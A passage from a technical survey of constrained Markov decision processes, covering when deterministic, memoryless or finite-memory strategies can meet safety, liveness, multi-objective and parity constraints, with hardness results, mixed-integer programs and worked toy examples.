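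### A threshold that holds from every state

For the single objectives earlier in the report, one MD strategy is optimal from every start state. With a constraint, the optimal strategy usually depends on the start state. Suppose an unavoidable step with a 5% risk of failing comes before the decision described at the start of this section. For p = 0.9, a run that starts at the decision should take the risky action with probability λ = 1/2. A run that starts one step earlier must satisfy 0.95 · (1 − 0.2λ) ≥ 0.9, which limits λ to about 0.26, so no single MR strategy is optimal from both states.

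An engineer may still want one strategy that is right in every state. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) seek a deterministic strategy that always takes the best-performing action among those that are safe enough, or the least dangerous action if none is. They want it to be deterministic so that people can explain its behaviour. They found that a natural way of computing such a strategy may never converge.

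Their example has one state with a choice. Action L leads to failure with probability 0.7 and to a second state with probability 0.3. Action R swaps these two probabilities. From the second state, the run returns to the first with probability 0.7 and otherwise reaches the goal. Each step costs 1, with λ = 0.95, and the probability of failing may be at most 0.85.

| Action now | Action on later visits | Probability of failing |
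|---|---|---|
| L | L | 0.89 |
| L | R | 0.82 |
| R | L | 0.73 |
| R | R | 0.59 |

L does better on the objective because it ends the run sooner. If the current strategy is R, switching to L appears safe, since the estimated probability of 0.82 is below the limit. But this estimate assumes that the agent will use R on later visits. Once the strategy is L, the probability rises to 0.89, which is above the limit, so the algorithm switches back to R and the cycle repeats.

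Lee and colleagues stop the oscillation by having the algorithm record every violation. Once L has exceeded the limit, it stays forbidden, and the algorithm settles on R. Their version for learning agents applies the idea to longer and longer time horizons and typically overestimates the danger, so it errs on the side of safety.

In this example, requiring a memoryless strategy to be deterministic raises the expected cost considerably. Always choosing R has an expected cost of 2.99. An MR strategy that chooses L with probability 0.82 on every visit has an expected cost of about 1.77, and its probability of failing stays within the limit from both states. A deterministic strategy with one bit of memory, which chooses L on the first visit and R later, has an expected cost of 1.85 and also meets the limit.

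### Constraints that the controller can postpone

If some strategy meets the safety threshold p, then some strategy maximises discounted reward among those that meet it. Consider a sequence of strategies that meet the threshold and whose rewards approach the best possible value. There are only finitely many histories of each length, so some subsequence converges to a limit strategy on every history. For each n, the limit strategy stays safe for n steps with probability at least p, so it also stays safe forever with probability at least p. Because of discounting, late rewards contribute little, so the limit strategy's reward is the limit of the subsequence's rewards, which is the best possible value. For p = 1, some MD strategy is optimal, as shown earlier by deleting actions.

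This argument fails for liveness constraints, which require something to happen eventually or infinitely often. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, prove that if a strategy must visit a set A infinitely often with probability 1, there may be no optimal strategy for discounted reward.

In their example, which we can read as a story about work and retirement, a worker chooses between doing one more shift and retiring for good. A shift pays 1 at the next step, and one step later he faces the same choice. He must retire with probability 1, after which he is in the retired state for ever and so visits it infinitely often. If he retires after k shifts, he earns

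λ · (1 − λ²ᵏ)/(1 − λ²).

For λ = 0.9, the worker earns 4.16 if he retires after ten shifts and 4.67 if he retires after twenty, and his reward approaches 4.74 as k grows. He earns the full 4.74 only if he never retires, which violates the constraint. Every strategy that meets the constraint can be improved by postponing retirement.

With infinite memory, the courier could resolve a similar conflict by attempting the bridge less and less often. Under discounting, retirement reduces the worker's reward whenever it happens, so even infinite memory does not help the worker.

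The only memoryless deterministic strategy that meets the worker's safety constraint is to retire at once, which earns nothing. He can get as close to 4.74 as he likes by counting shifts or by using a memoryless randomised strategy. For example, he earns about 4.50 if he retires with probability 0.01 at each choice.

Zeitler and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, both deterministic finite-memory strategies and MR strategies can meet such a constraint and come within ε of the supremum. They first restrict the MDP to states from which some strategy meets the constraint with probability 1. In this smaller MDP, the controller follows an MD strategy that maximises the reward for k steps, then switches permanently to an MD strategy that visits A infinitely often. If rewards lie between 0 and m, the switch reduces the expected discounted reward by at most λᵏ · m/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9, m = 1 and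 ε = 0.01, k = 66 is enough.

The MR strategy with the same discounted counts as this finite-memory strategy earns the same reward. It also meets the constraint, because both strategies use the same actions, so if the MR strategy could get stuck in an end component that misses A, the finite-memory strategy could too. An algorithm can find strategies of either kind in polynomial time, and the result extends to all ω-regular constraints that must hold with probability 1.

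They also turned the constraint into a penalty for learning agents. In their aircraft simulations, the agent followed a leading aircraft and earned rewards for using an experimental controller instead of a conventional one. An agent that has not reached its target by step T loses m/((1 − λ)λᵀ). After discounting, this is m/(1 − λ), the most any run can earn. In the hardest of the three scenarios, two aircraft had to keep taking turns in a target region without coming too close to each other. PPO with the penalty met the constraints in every test episode of all three scenarios. Without the penalty, it met them in 2%, 20% and 0% of episodes.

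## The cost of insisting on a memoryless deterministic strategy

Some designers want an MD strategy even where memory or randomisation would do better. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. Random choices make errors hard to reproduce, small devices have little memory, people often dislike randomised strategies in medicine, and a manufacturer wants every copy of a product to have the same design.

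When the search is restricted to MD strategies, maximising weighted sums of the objectives can miss the only solution. Suppose a controller makes a single decision between three actions, which achieve (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. If both thresholds are 0.4, the only MD strategy that meets them is to choose the third action. But this action does not maximise any weighted sum with weights w₁, w₂ ≥ 0 that are not both zero. It scores 0.4 · (w₁ + w₂), while the better of the other two scores max{w₁, w₂}, which is at least 0.5 · (w₁ + w₂). A controller that can randomise does not need the third action, because choosing between the first two with equal probability achieves (0.5, 0.5).

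MD strategies achieve only finitely many vectors, and some of these may lie well inside the convex set that general strategies achieve. In the example, an MD strategy can meet two positive thresholds only if neither exceeds 0.4, while a randomized strategy can meet any two thresholds that add up to at most 1. The loss has no general limit, since without the third action every MD strategy scores 0 on one of the objectives.

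Methods that search the full front therefore miss some of the strategies we now want. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists all deterministic strategies on the Pareto front of an MDP with a fixed number of steps. In the example, it would list only the first two actions.

### Why two objectives are enough to make the problem hard

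Delgrange and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some MD strategy meets a list of thresholds on expected rewards or reachability probabilities, even if there are only two. With general strategies, the same question takes polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives.

The problem is in NP because we can guess a memoryless deterministic strategy and check it by solving linear equations. Delgrange and colleagues prove it is NP-hard by reduction from the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

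Suppose a wholesaler receives an order from one of four regions, with probabilities 0.1, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45, and passes it on to one of two warehouses. Each warehouse must receive the order with probability at least 0.5. An MD strategy assigns each region to one warehouse, so the wholesaler has to split the four probabilities into two groups that each sum to 0.5. No such split exists, so no MD strategy meets both thresholds. Choosing the warehouse by tossing a fair coin does meet them. If the thresholds are instead 0.55 for the first warehouse and 0.45 for the second, an MD strategy can meet them by assigning the first and last regions to the first warehouse and the other two to the second.

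In general, let the numbers be a₁, …, aₙ with sum A, and let the target be z. Region i has probability aᵢ/A, and the thresholds for the first and second warehouses are z/A and 1 − z/A. The two warehouses' probabilities always add up to 1, so a strategy can meet both thresholds only with equality. It does so if and only if the values aᵢ of the regions assigned to the first warehouse add up to z.

Memory does not help the wholesaler, because he makes only one decision and can already see from the state where the order came from. The problem is therefore just as hard for deterministic strategies with unlimited memory. It is hard only when the probabilities have many digits, since with few digits we can list all the sums that occur.

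Earlier hardness proofs concern discounted rewards. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-complete for these rewards, and the subset sum construction builds on their ideas. Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once, is a special case of finding the best deterministic strategy under constraints.

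Suppose a salesman earns 1 whenever he is in his home town, including at the start. The states are the towns, the actions are the roads, and every move is deterministic. Under an MD strategy, he always leaves a given town by the same road. He therefore either repeats a loop of k different towns through home, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − λᵏ), or never returns home, for a total of 1. With four towns and λ = 3/4, the total is about 2.29 for a loop of two towns, 1.73 for three and 1.46 for four. If we minimise the total over MD strategies while requiring it to be at least 1.3, the minimum is therefore about 1.46 exactly when the map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

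With memory, the salesman could reach this total without visiting every town. Suppose three villages each have a single road, leading to a central town, and the salesman lives in one of the villages. He can go to the central town, a second village, back to the central town and then home, which takes four steps and earns him 1.46 without visiting the third village. The salesman's problem is hard because memory is banned, whereas the wholesaler's is hard because randomisation is banned.

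*A non-standard branch and bound method for the Hamiltonian cycle problem* uses the linear program for long-run averages to search for Hamiltonian cycles. According to the paper, Krass and Filar were the first to study these cycles through MDPs.

### Adding yes-or-no variables to the linear program

Delgrange and colleagues cannot try every MD strategy, because their benchmarks often have more than 10^10,000 of them. They instead use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. MILP is also NP-complete, but solvers can often handle large instances.

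One version starts from the earlier linear program for absorbing targets, in which y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the run takes action a in state s. It adds a variable x(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the strategy chooses a in s and 0 otherwise:

Σₐ x(s, a) = 1,

0 ≤ y(s, a) ≤ V(s) · x(s, a).

Here V(s) is an upper bound on the expected number of visits to s. The second line forces y(s, a) to be 0 if the strategy does not choose a, and has no effect otherwise.

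For the climber with a threshold for each of two summits, the linear program's only solution had one expected attempt on the west ridge and half an attempt on the east face. This requires both choice variables to be positive, but they are whole numbers that add up to 1, so no MD strategy works. A solver establishes this by first allowing fractions, which gives a solution, and then branching on x = 1 and x = 0 for the west ridge. Both branches fail because each rules out one of the summits. In a large MDP, one failed branch can eliminate a huge number of strategies at once.

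This version counts rewards over the whole run, so it does not directly cover objectives that stop counting at different targets. For those, Delgrange and colleagues use one variable v(s) per state and objective for the expected reward from s. If R(s, a, t) is the reward for moving from s to t with action a, and U(s) is an upper bound on the expected reward from s, the constraints for a reward to be maximised are

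q(s, a) ≤ Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · (R(s, a, t) + v(t)),

0 ≤ q(s, a) ≤ U(s) · x(s, a),

v(s) ≤ Σₐ q(s, a).

Only the chosen action can have q(s, a) > 0, so v(s) is at most the expected reward of that action. The thresholds apply to v at the start state. This version needs a separate set of variables for each objective, while the version with expected counts uses a single set for all.

For discounted rewards, Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards*, had already reduced the search for MD strategies to mixed-integer programming. Their method also works when rewards and costs have different discount factors, a case for which they knew of no earlier practical algorithm. Banning randomisation helps in this case. Each discount factor needs its own expected counts, and an MR strategy must use the same action probabilities in all of them,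 a condition that is not linear because it equates ratios of variables. For an MD strategy, it is enough to link all the counts to the same choice variables.

### Loops that never reach the target

The constraints on v have the same weakness as the equation for reachability. If the courier receives a reward of 1 on reaching North but always takes the south road and returns, it never receives the reward. The constraints then reduce to v(Depot) ≤ v(South) and v(South) ≤ v(Depot), yet setting both values to 1 satisfies them.

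To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues add yes-or-no variables that mark the states in which the strategy is stuck in a loop without reward, and they set v to 0 in those states. The action chosen in a marked state must stay in the same end component and lead only to marked states. The program therefore cannot mark a state from which the strategy might still escape.

The program also needs a rule that prevents it from leaving a loop unmarked. Its equations describe one unit of flow, split equally among the states of the end component. The flow follows the strategy's actions, and all of it must leave, either at a marked state or through an action that may leave the component. If the strategy loops forever and no state in the loop is marked, the flow can't leave and the equations have no solution. At least one state in the loop must therefore be marked, and the first rule extends the marks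 to the rest. In the courier's case, the Depot and South are both marked, so v(Depot) = 0.

The version with expected counts has the opposite problem. It would reject every strategy that might loop forever, even one that meets all the thresholds, because the expected counts would be infinite. Marked states therefore act as exits in this version too.

### Adding a fixed amount of memory

The same programs can find deterministic strategies with K memory modes. We replace each state s with K copies (s, m), one for each mode m, and each action a with K copies (a, m′), where m′ is the next mode. An MD strategy in this product chooses both an action and a memory update, so it corresponds to a deterministic strategy with K modes in the original MDP.

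Adding memory makes the program larger. With 1,000 states, two actions in each and four memory modes, the number of choice variables rises from 2,000 to 32,000. Restricting how the memory updates makes the program smaller. For example, we can allow only a counter that stays the same or increases by one, although this may rule out the best strategy.

One bit of memory can make a large difference. In an example from Delgrange and colleagues, the best memoryless deterministic strategies achieve (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). A deterministic strategy that acts differently on its first visit to one state achieves (1, 0.8).

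The number of modes a deterministic strategy needs depends on the thresholds. Suppose a player can stop and take a small prize, or toss a fair coin. Heads wins a large prize and ends the game, and tails returns the player to the same decision. The player wants the small prize with probability at least 1/8 and the large one with probability at least 7/8. The only deterministic solution is to toss up to three times and then stop, which takes four modes. Thresholds of 1/1024 and 1023/1024 require eleven modes. For 1/3 and 2/3, no deterministic strategy works, because the probability of the small prize is always 0 or a power of 1/2. A randomized memoryless strategy can meet any of these pairs of thresholds. For the first pair, it stops with probability 1/15 at each decision.

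### How well the programs work in practice

Delgrange and colleagues also use the programs to approximate the whole MD front. They repeatedly maximise a weighted sum, each time within a region of vectors they have not yet settled. Restricting the search to a region lets them find strategies that weighted sums alone would miss. In the example with three actions, maximising the sum gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). If both components must be at least 0.01, the only remaining vector is (0.4, 0.4).

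They implemented this in Storm, a tool for verifying probabilistic systems, with the commercial solver Gurobi. They tested 25 versions of 13 benchmarks from scheduling, planning and protocol design, with a limit of two hours per run. With a precision of 1% of each objective's range, 22 of the 25 runs finished. With a precision of 0.1%, only 12 did, mostly because there were many more points to find. The table gives some of the results for 1%.

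| Benchmark | Objectives | States | Seconds | Points found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling, small | 3 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Job scheduling, larger | 3 | 117 | 2,042 | 76 |
| Rover | 2 | about 40,000 | 258 | 47 |
| Unmanned aircraft | 2 | about 400,000 | 3,546 | 36 |
| Mutual exclusion | 3 | 1,795 | over 7,200 | 65 when stopped |

The number of states does not predict difficulty well. The larger scheduling problem has only 117 states, no non-trivial end components and few choices per state, yet it took almost eight times as long as the rover problem. The solver also matters. With the free solver GLPK on a single core, only 8 of the 25 runs finished at 1%. The version with expected counts was faster than the one with values on almost every benchmark where both applied. Storm checked every strategy exactly, so rounding errors in the solver could not produce false successes, but they could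 still make the solver miss a better strategy.

For one benchmark, a polling system with 233 states, Delgrange and colleagues plotted the Pareto front for memoryless deterministic strategies against the front for general strategies. The plot covers values from roughly 0.17 to 0.20, so the differences it shows are at most a few hundredths. Deterministic strategies that switch once between two modes closed a noticeable part of the gap. They did better than deterministic strategies that remember which targets the run has visited, although that memory would be enough for the full front if randomisation were allowed. One benchmark is little evidence of how large the gap usually is.

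### Approximating the best deterministic strategy

If an exact answer takes too long, a designer may accept a deterministic strategy that meets the constraint and earns nearly as much as the best one. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm for finding such strategies in MDPs with a fixed number of steps H and one constraint. The constraint can limit the expected total cost, the total cost of every possible run, or the running total at every step of every possible run. For every ε > 0, the algorithm either finds a deterministic strategy that meets the constraint and has an expected reward within ε of the best such strategy's, or correctly reports that none exists.

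With S states, A actions and rewards of size at most r, the running time is proportional to

H⁷ · S⁵ · A · r³ / ε³.

The algorithm's running time is polynomial if r is not too large. If all rewards are non-negative, a variant comes within a factor of 1 − ε of the best reward, and its running time depends on r only through its logarithm. Whether such algorithms exist for expected costs had been open for almost 25 years, since Feinberg proved the problem hard.

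The algorithm turns the problem around. Instead of maximising the reward within a cost limit, it minimises the cost of earning at least a given reward v. The controller keeps v as a demand alongside the state, much as it kept a risk budget in the previous section. When it takes action a in state s, it sets a demand vₜ for each possible next state t such that

r(s, a) + Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · vₜ ≥ v.

The best reward is the largest initial demand that the controller can meet within the cost limit.

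Suppose the wholesaler earns 1 if the first warehouse gets the order, but may send it there with probability at most 0.5. The best deterministic strategy sends only orders from the last region to that warehouse and earns 0.45. To find this strategy, the algorithm must decide which regions get a demand of 1 and which get 0. This is a knapsack problem, so it is hard to solve exactly. McMahan's algorithm goes through the regions one at a time and rounds the partial sums of the reward, which leaves only a moderate number of cases. It does not round the cost, so the strategy never exceeds the limit.

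A safety threshold fits this framework if there is a deadline and unsafe states are absorbing, because the probability of failing is then the expected value of a cost of 1 charged on failure. Two safety thresholds do not fit, because with more than one constraint it is NP-hard even to find a deterministic strategy that meets them all, as the example of the wholesaler's two warehouses shows. McMahan also notes that no such approximation is possible for constraints on the probability that the total cost exceeds a bound.

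The algorithm's strategies are deterministic but not memoryless, since they depend on the current demand and the step number. The salesman's problem shows that we cannot expect the same guarantee for MD strategies. With n towns and λ = 1 − 1/n, the totals for loops of n and n − 1 towns differ by more than 1/(3n). An algorithm that found an MD strategy within 1/(3n) of the best in time polynomial in n would therefore find a Hamiltonian cycle whenever there is one, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

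### Temporal formulas

For requirements in the logic PCTL, banning memory and randomisation makes the search much easier. Baier, Größer and colleagues (2004) showed in *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that finding a strategy for a PCTL formula is NP-hard, and that it is NP-complete for MD strategies. An MD strategy produces a finite Markov chain, on which we can check the formula in polynomial time by evaluating its innermost subformulas first. The problem is hard even without nested probabilities, as in the wholesaler's problem, where "each warehouse receives the order with probability at least 0.5" is already a PCTL formula.

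With general strategies, no algorithm can solve the problem. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006) proved this in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* by encoding the computations of a counter machine. A strategy with unlimited memory can behave differently after every history, so the probabilities that appear in the formula can take infinitely many values, enough to represent the counters. Even an algorithm that could look up whether any given program halts could not solve the problem. Ohlmann and colleagues list the case of general strategies for full PCTL as unknown, but the 2006 proof uses only standard PCTL operators, so it settles the question.

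| Strategies allowed | Finding a strategy for a PCTL formula |
|---|---|
| MD | NP-complete |
| MR | In PSPACE |
| Finite memory, no fixed limit | Undecidable |
| General | Undecidable, and harder than the halting problem |

An algorithm can search for a finite-memory strategy by trying larger and larger machines. It will find a suitable one if it exists, but otherwise the search may never end. For MR strategies, Brázdil and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers is at most a given integer. The exact complexity of that question is a long-standing open problem.

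*Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (2022) considers simpler formulas, which express requirements that must hold at every step but depend only on a bounded number of future steps. For these formulas, the problem is again NP-complete with MD strategies and undecidable with general ones.

If all probability thresholds in the formula are 0 or 1, an algorithm can decide whether a general strategy exists. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that deciding this takes exponential time in the worst case. They also show that such formulas can require infinite memory. Their example amounts to a controller that repeatedly chooses which of two lamps to favour. The favoured lamp stays lit, while the other goes dark for a moment with probability 3/4, after which both are lit again. Whenever a lamp is lit, it must have a positive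 probability of staying lit for ever.

No finite-memory strategy meets this requirement. Such a strategy produces a finite Markov chain, in which almost every run ends up in a set of states that it keeps revisiting. At least one lamp goes dark somewhere in this set, so whenever that lamp is lit, it almost surely goes dark again later.

A counter without an upper limit solves the problem. The controller favours A and sets the counter to 1. It adds 1 whenever B goes dark and subtracts 1 whenever B stays lit. If the counter reaches 0, the controller switches to B and starts again with the roles reversed. The counter tends to rise, so with probability 2/3 a new phase never ends, and A then stays lit for ever. From any value c, B stays lit c times in a row with probability (1/4)ᶜ, which brings the counter to 0. The controller then favours B and, with probability 2/3, never switches back, so B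 always has a positive chance of staying lit for ever too.

Fixing the number of memory modes in advance avoids undecidability and still allows randomisation. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2017) does this for a more expressive logic. Its algorithm translates the formula and the MDP into systems of equations and inequalities, some of them nonlinear, whose solutions are the action probabilities of the suitable strategies.

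## Requirements on every run combined with probability thresholds

A controller may have to satisfy one condition on every possible run and another only with some probability. If the condition required on every run is a safety objective, deleting actions enforces it, as we saw earlier, and leaves an ordinary MDP. If it requires something to happen eventually, deleting actions is not enough, and the controller may need memory even for a single probability threshold.

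### Trying again, but not for ever

Suppose each call to an office gets through with probability 1/2, independently of the others. After a busy signal, the caller can ring again or give up for good. On every possible run, she must eventually get through or give up. This requirement is a parity condition if the state in which she decides has number 1 and the two absorbing states, "connected" and "gave up", have number 2.

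She has two MD strategies. If she always rings, she breaks the rule, because the line may be busy every time. If she gives up at once, she never gets through. Choosing at random does not help, because if she rings with any positive probability each time, it is still possible that she always rings and the line is always busy.

With a counter, she can call up to N times and then give up. This succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, as with the courier's attempts at the drawbridge, so a threshold of 0.9 requires four calls. She needs five memory modes, one for each call and one for giving up. Yamauchi and Tei (2026) prove in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* that m modes never allow more than m − 1 calls. This is because the caller could repeat the same loop forever if a mode occurred twice during a series of busy signals. If the line is free only one time in a hundred, a threshold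 of 0.9 requires 230 calls.

No strategy attains the value 1, even with unlimited memory. To obey the rule, the caller must be certain to give up after some number N of busy signals, so she fails with probability at least 2⁻ᴺ. As in the retirement example, she can improve any permitted strategy by waiting longer.

The MD strategy of always ringing gets through with probability 1 and breaks the rule on only a single run, which has probability zero. It would therefore be enough if the rule only had to hold almost surely.

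### A bounded phase, then a switch

The caller first acts to maximize the probability, then follows the rule after a fixed number of steps. In *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017) turned this idea into a method for any sure parity condition combined with a reachability threshold.

The method starts with the parity condition alone. Since this condition must hold on every run, we can replace chance with an adversary, which turns the MDP into a two-player parity game without chance. In this game, the controller has a single MD strategy τ that guarantees the parity condition from every state where any strategy can. We delete all other states and every action that may lead to them.

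Let σ be an MD strategy that maximises the probability of reaching the target in the remaining MDP. Let v be that probability and c the threshold. If v > c, there is a number k such that σ reaches the target within k steps with probability above c. The controller follows σ for k steps and τ from then on. Every run satisfies the parity condition, because the condition does not depend on the first k steps. The controller needs only a counter up to k.

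If v < c, no strategy works. The case v = c is harder because the controller must not lose any probability by switching. For the caller with c = 1, no strategy works. But if we relax the rule and let her ring for ever as long as she takes infinitely many breaks, she can alternate between a call and a break. This satisfies the new rule on every run and gets her through almost surely. She needs two memory modes, since with an MD strategy she would either never take a break or never ring.

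To decide the case v = c in general, Berthon and colleagues modify the MDP. They delete every action that lowers the best probability of reaching the target, but only before the run reaches it. They also delete the states from which the target is out of reach, and rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes to sum to 1. A run that enters a deleted state is one of the unavoidable failures, so the controller can follow τ from there. They then use a two-player game that combines a parity and a Büchi condition to decide whether some strategy in the modified MDP reaches the target almost surely and satisfies the parity condition surely.

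Finite memory is therefore always enough for one sure parity condition and one reachability threshold. The decision problem is in NP ∩ coNP and is at least as hard as solving parity games, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

The counter can be very large. If each call gets through with probability 2⁻²⁰, the caller has to ring about 727,000 times to succeed with probability 1/2. The number of memory modes can therefore be exponential in the number of digits of the transition probabilities. Berthon and colleagues restated the theorem in 2024 with a polynomial bound on the memory, which this example contradicts.

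### When finite memory achieves 0 and infinite memory 1

The bounded phase works for reachability because a run that has reached its target has met the objective permanently. If the threshold applies to a second parity condition instead, the controller has to keep working towards both conditions forever.

Suppose an archive can send each backup over a line that works half the time, or post it on tape, which always works. Backups must keep arriving forever on every run, and the archive wants to maximise the probability that it posts only finitely many tapes. This example is adapted from Berthon and colleagues.

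A finite-memory strategy that obeys the rule must post a tape after some fixed number N of failures in a row. Otherwise it could repeat a memory mode while the line keeps failing, and go on forever without a backup. At any point, the next N attempts all fail with probability 2⁻ᴺ. Runs of N failures therefore almost surely occur infinitely often, so the archive posts infinitely many tapes and the strategy achieves probability 0.

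With infinite memory the archive can achieve probability 1. It works in rounds, and in round i it makes up to i attempts to use the line. If one succeeds, the next round begins, and if all fail, it posts a tape first. Each round ends with a backup, so the rule holds on every run. The archive posts a tape in round i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, and

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

so the expected number of tapes over the whole infinite run is 1. The number of tapes is therefore finite with probability one.

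If the rounds begin at fixed times, a step counter and one bit are enough memory for this strategy. The counter shows which round it is, and the bit records whether a backup has arrived in that round. Berthon and colleagues list as an open question whether a step counter and one bit always suffice for a sure and an almost-sure parity condition in a finite MDP.

Now suppose that the archive can switch to tape only for good. It can still use rounds, starting with five attempts in the first round, six in the next and so on, and switch to tape if every attempt in a round fails. It then never switches with probability

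(1 − 2⁻⁵)(1 − 2⁻⁶)(1 − 2⁻⁷)… ≈ 0.94.

Starting with longer rounds brings this probability as close to 1 as desired. No strategy achieves exactly 1, because on the run where the line always fails, the archive has to switch after finitely many steps, and that finite history has positive probability. Finite-memory strategies still achieve only 0, because they almost surely switch eventually.

The two versions of the archive correspond to two kinds of end component in the 2017 paper. In both kinds, some strategy satisfies both parity conditions almost surely without leaving the component. In an "ultra-good" end component, the controller can also repair the sure condition without leaving, as the archive does by posting a single tape, so it can satisfy the second condition with probability 1. In a "very good" one, it may have to leave to repair the sure condition, so it can only satisfy the second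 with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

The algorithm first deletes the states from which the controller cannot guarantee the sure condition. For a threshold of "more than c", it then checks whether the controller can reach a very good end component with probability above c. A threshold of "at least c" adds the case where c is the supremum of the achievable probabilities. In that case, the controller must reach an ultra-good end component with probability at least c while guaranteeing the sure condition. Both problems are again in NP ∩ coNP.

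The proofs imply that the supremum equals the highest probability, after the deletion, of satisfying both parity conditions in the same run. Satisfying both is a single Muller objective, for which an MR strategy is optimal. So apart from the deletion, requiring the first condition on every run, instead of only on the runs counted toward the probability, does not lower the supremum. It can change how much memory the controller needs and whether any strategy attains the supremum.

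Restricting strategies to finite memory changes the problem, since the best value may drop from 1 to 0. Berthon and colleagues report that Chatterjee and Piterman studied this restriction for one sure and one almost-sure parity condition. The problem stays in NP ∩ coNP for MDPs and is coNP-complete for two-player stochastic games.

### Several sure and almost-sure parity conditions

A strategy satisfies several sure conditions exactly when every run satisfies all of them, so we can replace them with their conjunction as one sure condition. Several almost-sure conditions also merge into one, as they did for safety. Any list of sure and almost-sure parity conditions therefore reduces to one sure condition and one almost-sure condition. A conjunction of parity conditions is a Muller objective, and we can use an automaton to translate it into one parity condition on a larger MDP.

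We cannot merge a sure condition with an almost-sure one. The archive can surely keep its backups arriving, and it can almost surely post finitely many tapes, but it cannot do both surely, because on the run where the line always fails, every backup is a tape and it must post infinitely many. We also cannot merge conditions whose thresholds are strictly between 0 and 1, as we saw with the driver carrying the fragile parcel.

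The enlarged MDP can be exponentially bigger, so the reduction does not by itself give the best complexity. According to the survey of results by Berthon and colleagues, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP for one sure parity condition and any number of almost-sure ones. With any number of both kinds, it is in P^NP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may call a solver for NP problems. In both cases the controller may need infinite memory.

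### One sure condition and several targets

In 2024 Berthon and colleagues combined one sure parity condition with probability thresholds for n absorbing targets. A memoryless randomized (MR) strategy from the linear program is enough without the sure condition. When that condition is added, the kind of strategy needed depends on whether the thresholds are strict ("more than p") or not ("at least p").

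Strict thresholds are the easy case. After the usual deletion, the sure condition makes no difference to which strict thresholds the controller can meet. It follows the MR strategy for a bounded number of steps and then switches to τ. To find a bound that works for one target, let P be the probability that the MR strategy reaches it, and let E be the expected number of steps until then, counting 0 for runs that never get there. By Markov's inequality, the strategy has reached the target within B steps with probability at least

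P − E/(B + 1),

so any B above E/(P − p) is large enough. The largest of these bounds works for all the targets at once. For the caller with p = 0.9, we have P = 1 and E = 2, so the formula asks for 21 calls where four are enough. The bound is crude, but it shows that a counter of at most exponential size suffices.

When the thresholds are not strict, points on the boundary of the achievable set are difficult to handle. The paper's example is a television game show in which a contestant can win a bike, a surfboard or both. He chooses one of two pairs of dice, then repeatedly chooses which die of that pair to roll until the game ends.

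- In pair 1, the red die has three faces that mean "roll again", two with the bike and one with both prizes. Every face of the green die shows the board.
- In pair 2, the red die has three faces that mean "roll again", two with the board and one with both prizes. The green die has two faces with the bike, two with the board and two with both.

The broadcaster wants the game to end on every run, within a limit fixed in advance. The contestant has four essentially different MD strategies.

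| Strategy | Probability of the bike | Probability of the board | Ends on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, always red | 1 | 1/3 | No |
| Pair 1, green | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Pair 2, always red | 1/3 | 1 | No |
| Pair 2, green | 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes |

Without the broadcaster's rule, the contestant can achieve every point on the edge from (1, 1/3) to (1/3, 1), where the two probabilities add up to 4/3. With the rule, he can still achieve every point below this edge for which both probabilities are less than 1, but only some of the points on the edge itself.

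With pair 1, only the red die keeps the sum at 4/3, since the green die gives a sum of 1. To stay on the edge he would have to keep rolling the red die for ever, which the rule forbids. With pair 2, both dice keep the sum at 4/3, so he can stop with the green die whenever he likes. If he rolls the red die up to k times and then the green one, he achieves

bike = 1/3 + (1/3) · 2⁻ᵏ, board = 1 − (1/3) · 2⁻ᵏ.

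For k = 0 this is (2/3, 2/3), for k = 1 it is (1/2, 5/6), and as k grows it approaches (1/3, 1) without reaching it. By mixing these strategies, he can achieve every point on the edge from (2/3, 2/3) up to but not including (1/3, 1). He cannot achieve any point between (2/3, 2/3) and (1, 1/3), such as (5/6, 1/2), because winning the bike with probability above 2/3 requires pair 1.

The algorithm for non-strict thresholds follows the same reasoning. It finds the smallest face of the front that contains the required point and deletes all actions that do not maximise the corresponding weighted sum. In the remaining MDP, it deletes every state from which the controller cannot both surely satisfy the parity condition and almost surely reach some target. These deletions may shrink the front, so the algorithm recomputes it.

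For the point (1/2, 5/6), both weights are 1. The algorithm deletes the green die of pair 1. Pair 1 then offers no way to end the game surely, so the algorithm deletes that pair too. The new front is the segment from (1/3, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). The required point lies strictly between its ends, so the contestant can achieve it.

The proof for such interior points again uses a bounded phase followed by a switch. We can surround a point strictly inside a face with other points of that face. For each surrounding point, the controller follows a suitable MR strategy for k steps, then switches to a strategy that secures the parity condition and almost surely reaches a target. Both strategies use only the remaining actions, so the resulting vector is still on the face, and for large k it is arbitrarily close to the surrounding point. For large enough k, the resulting vectors therefore still surround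 the original point, so a mixture of these strategies achieves it exactly.

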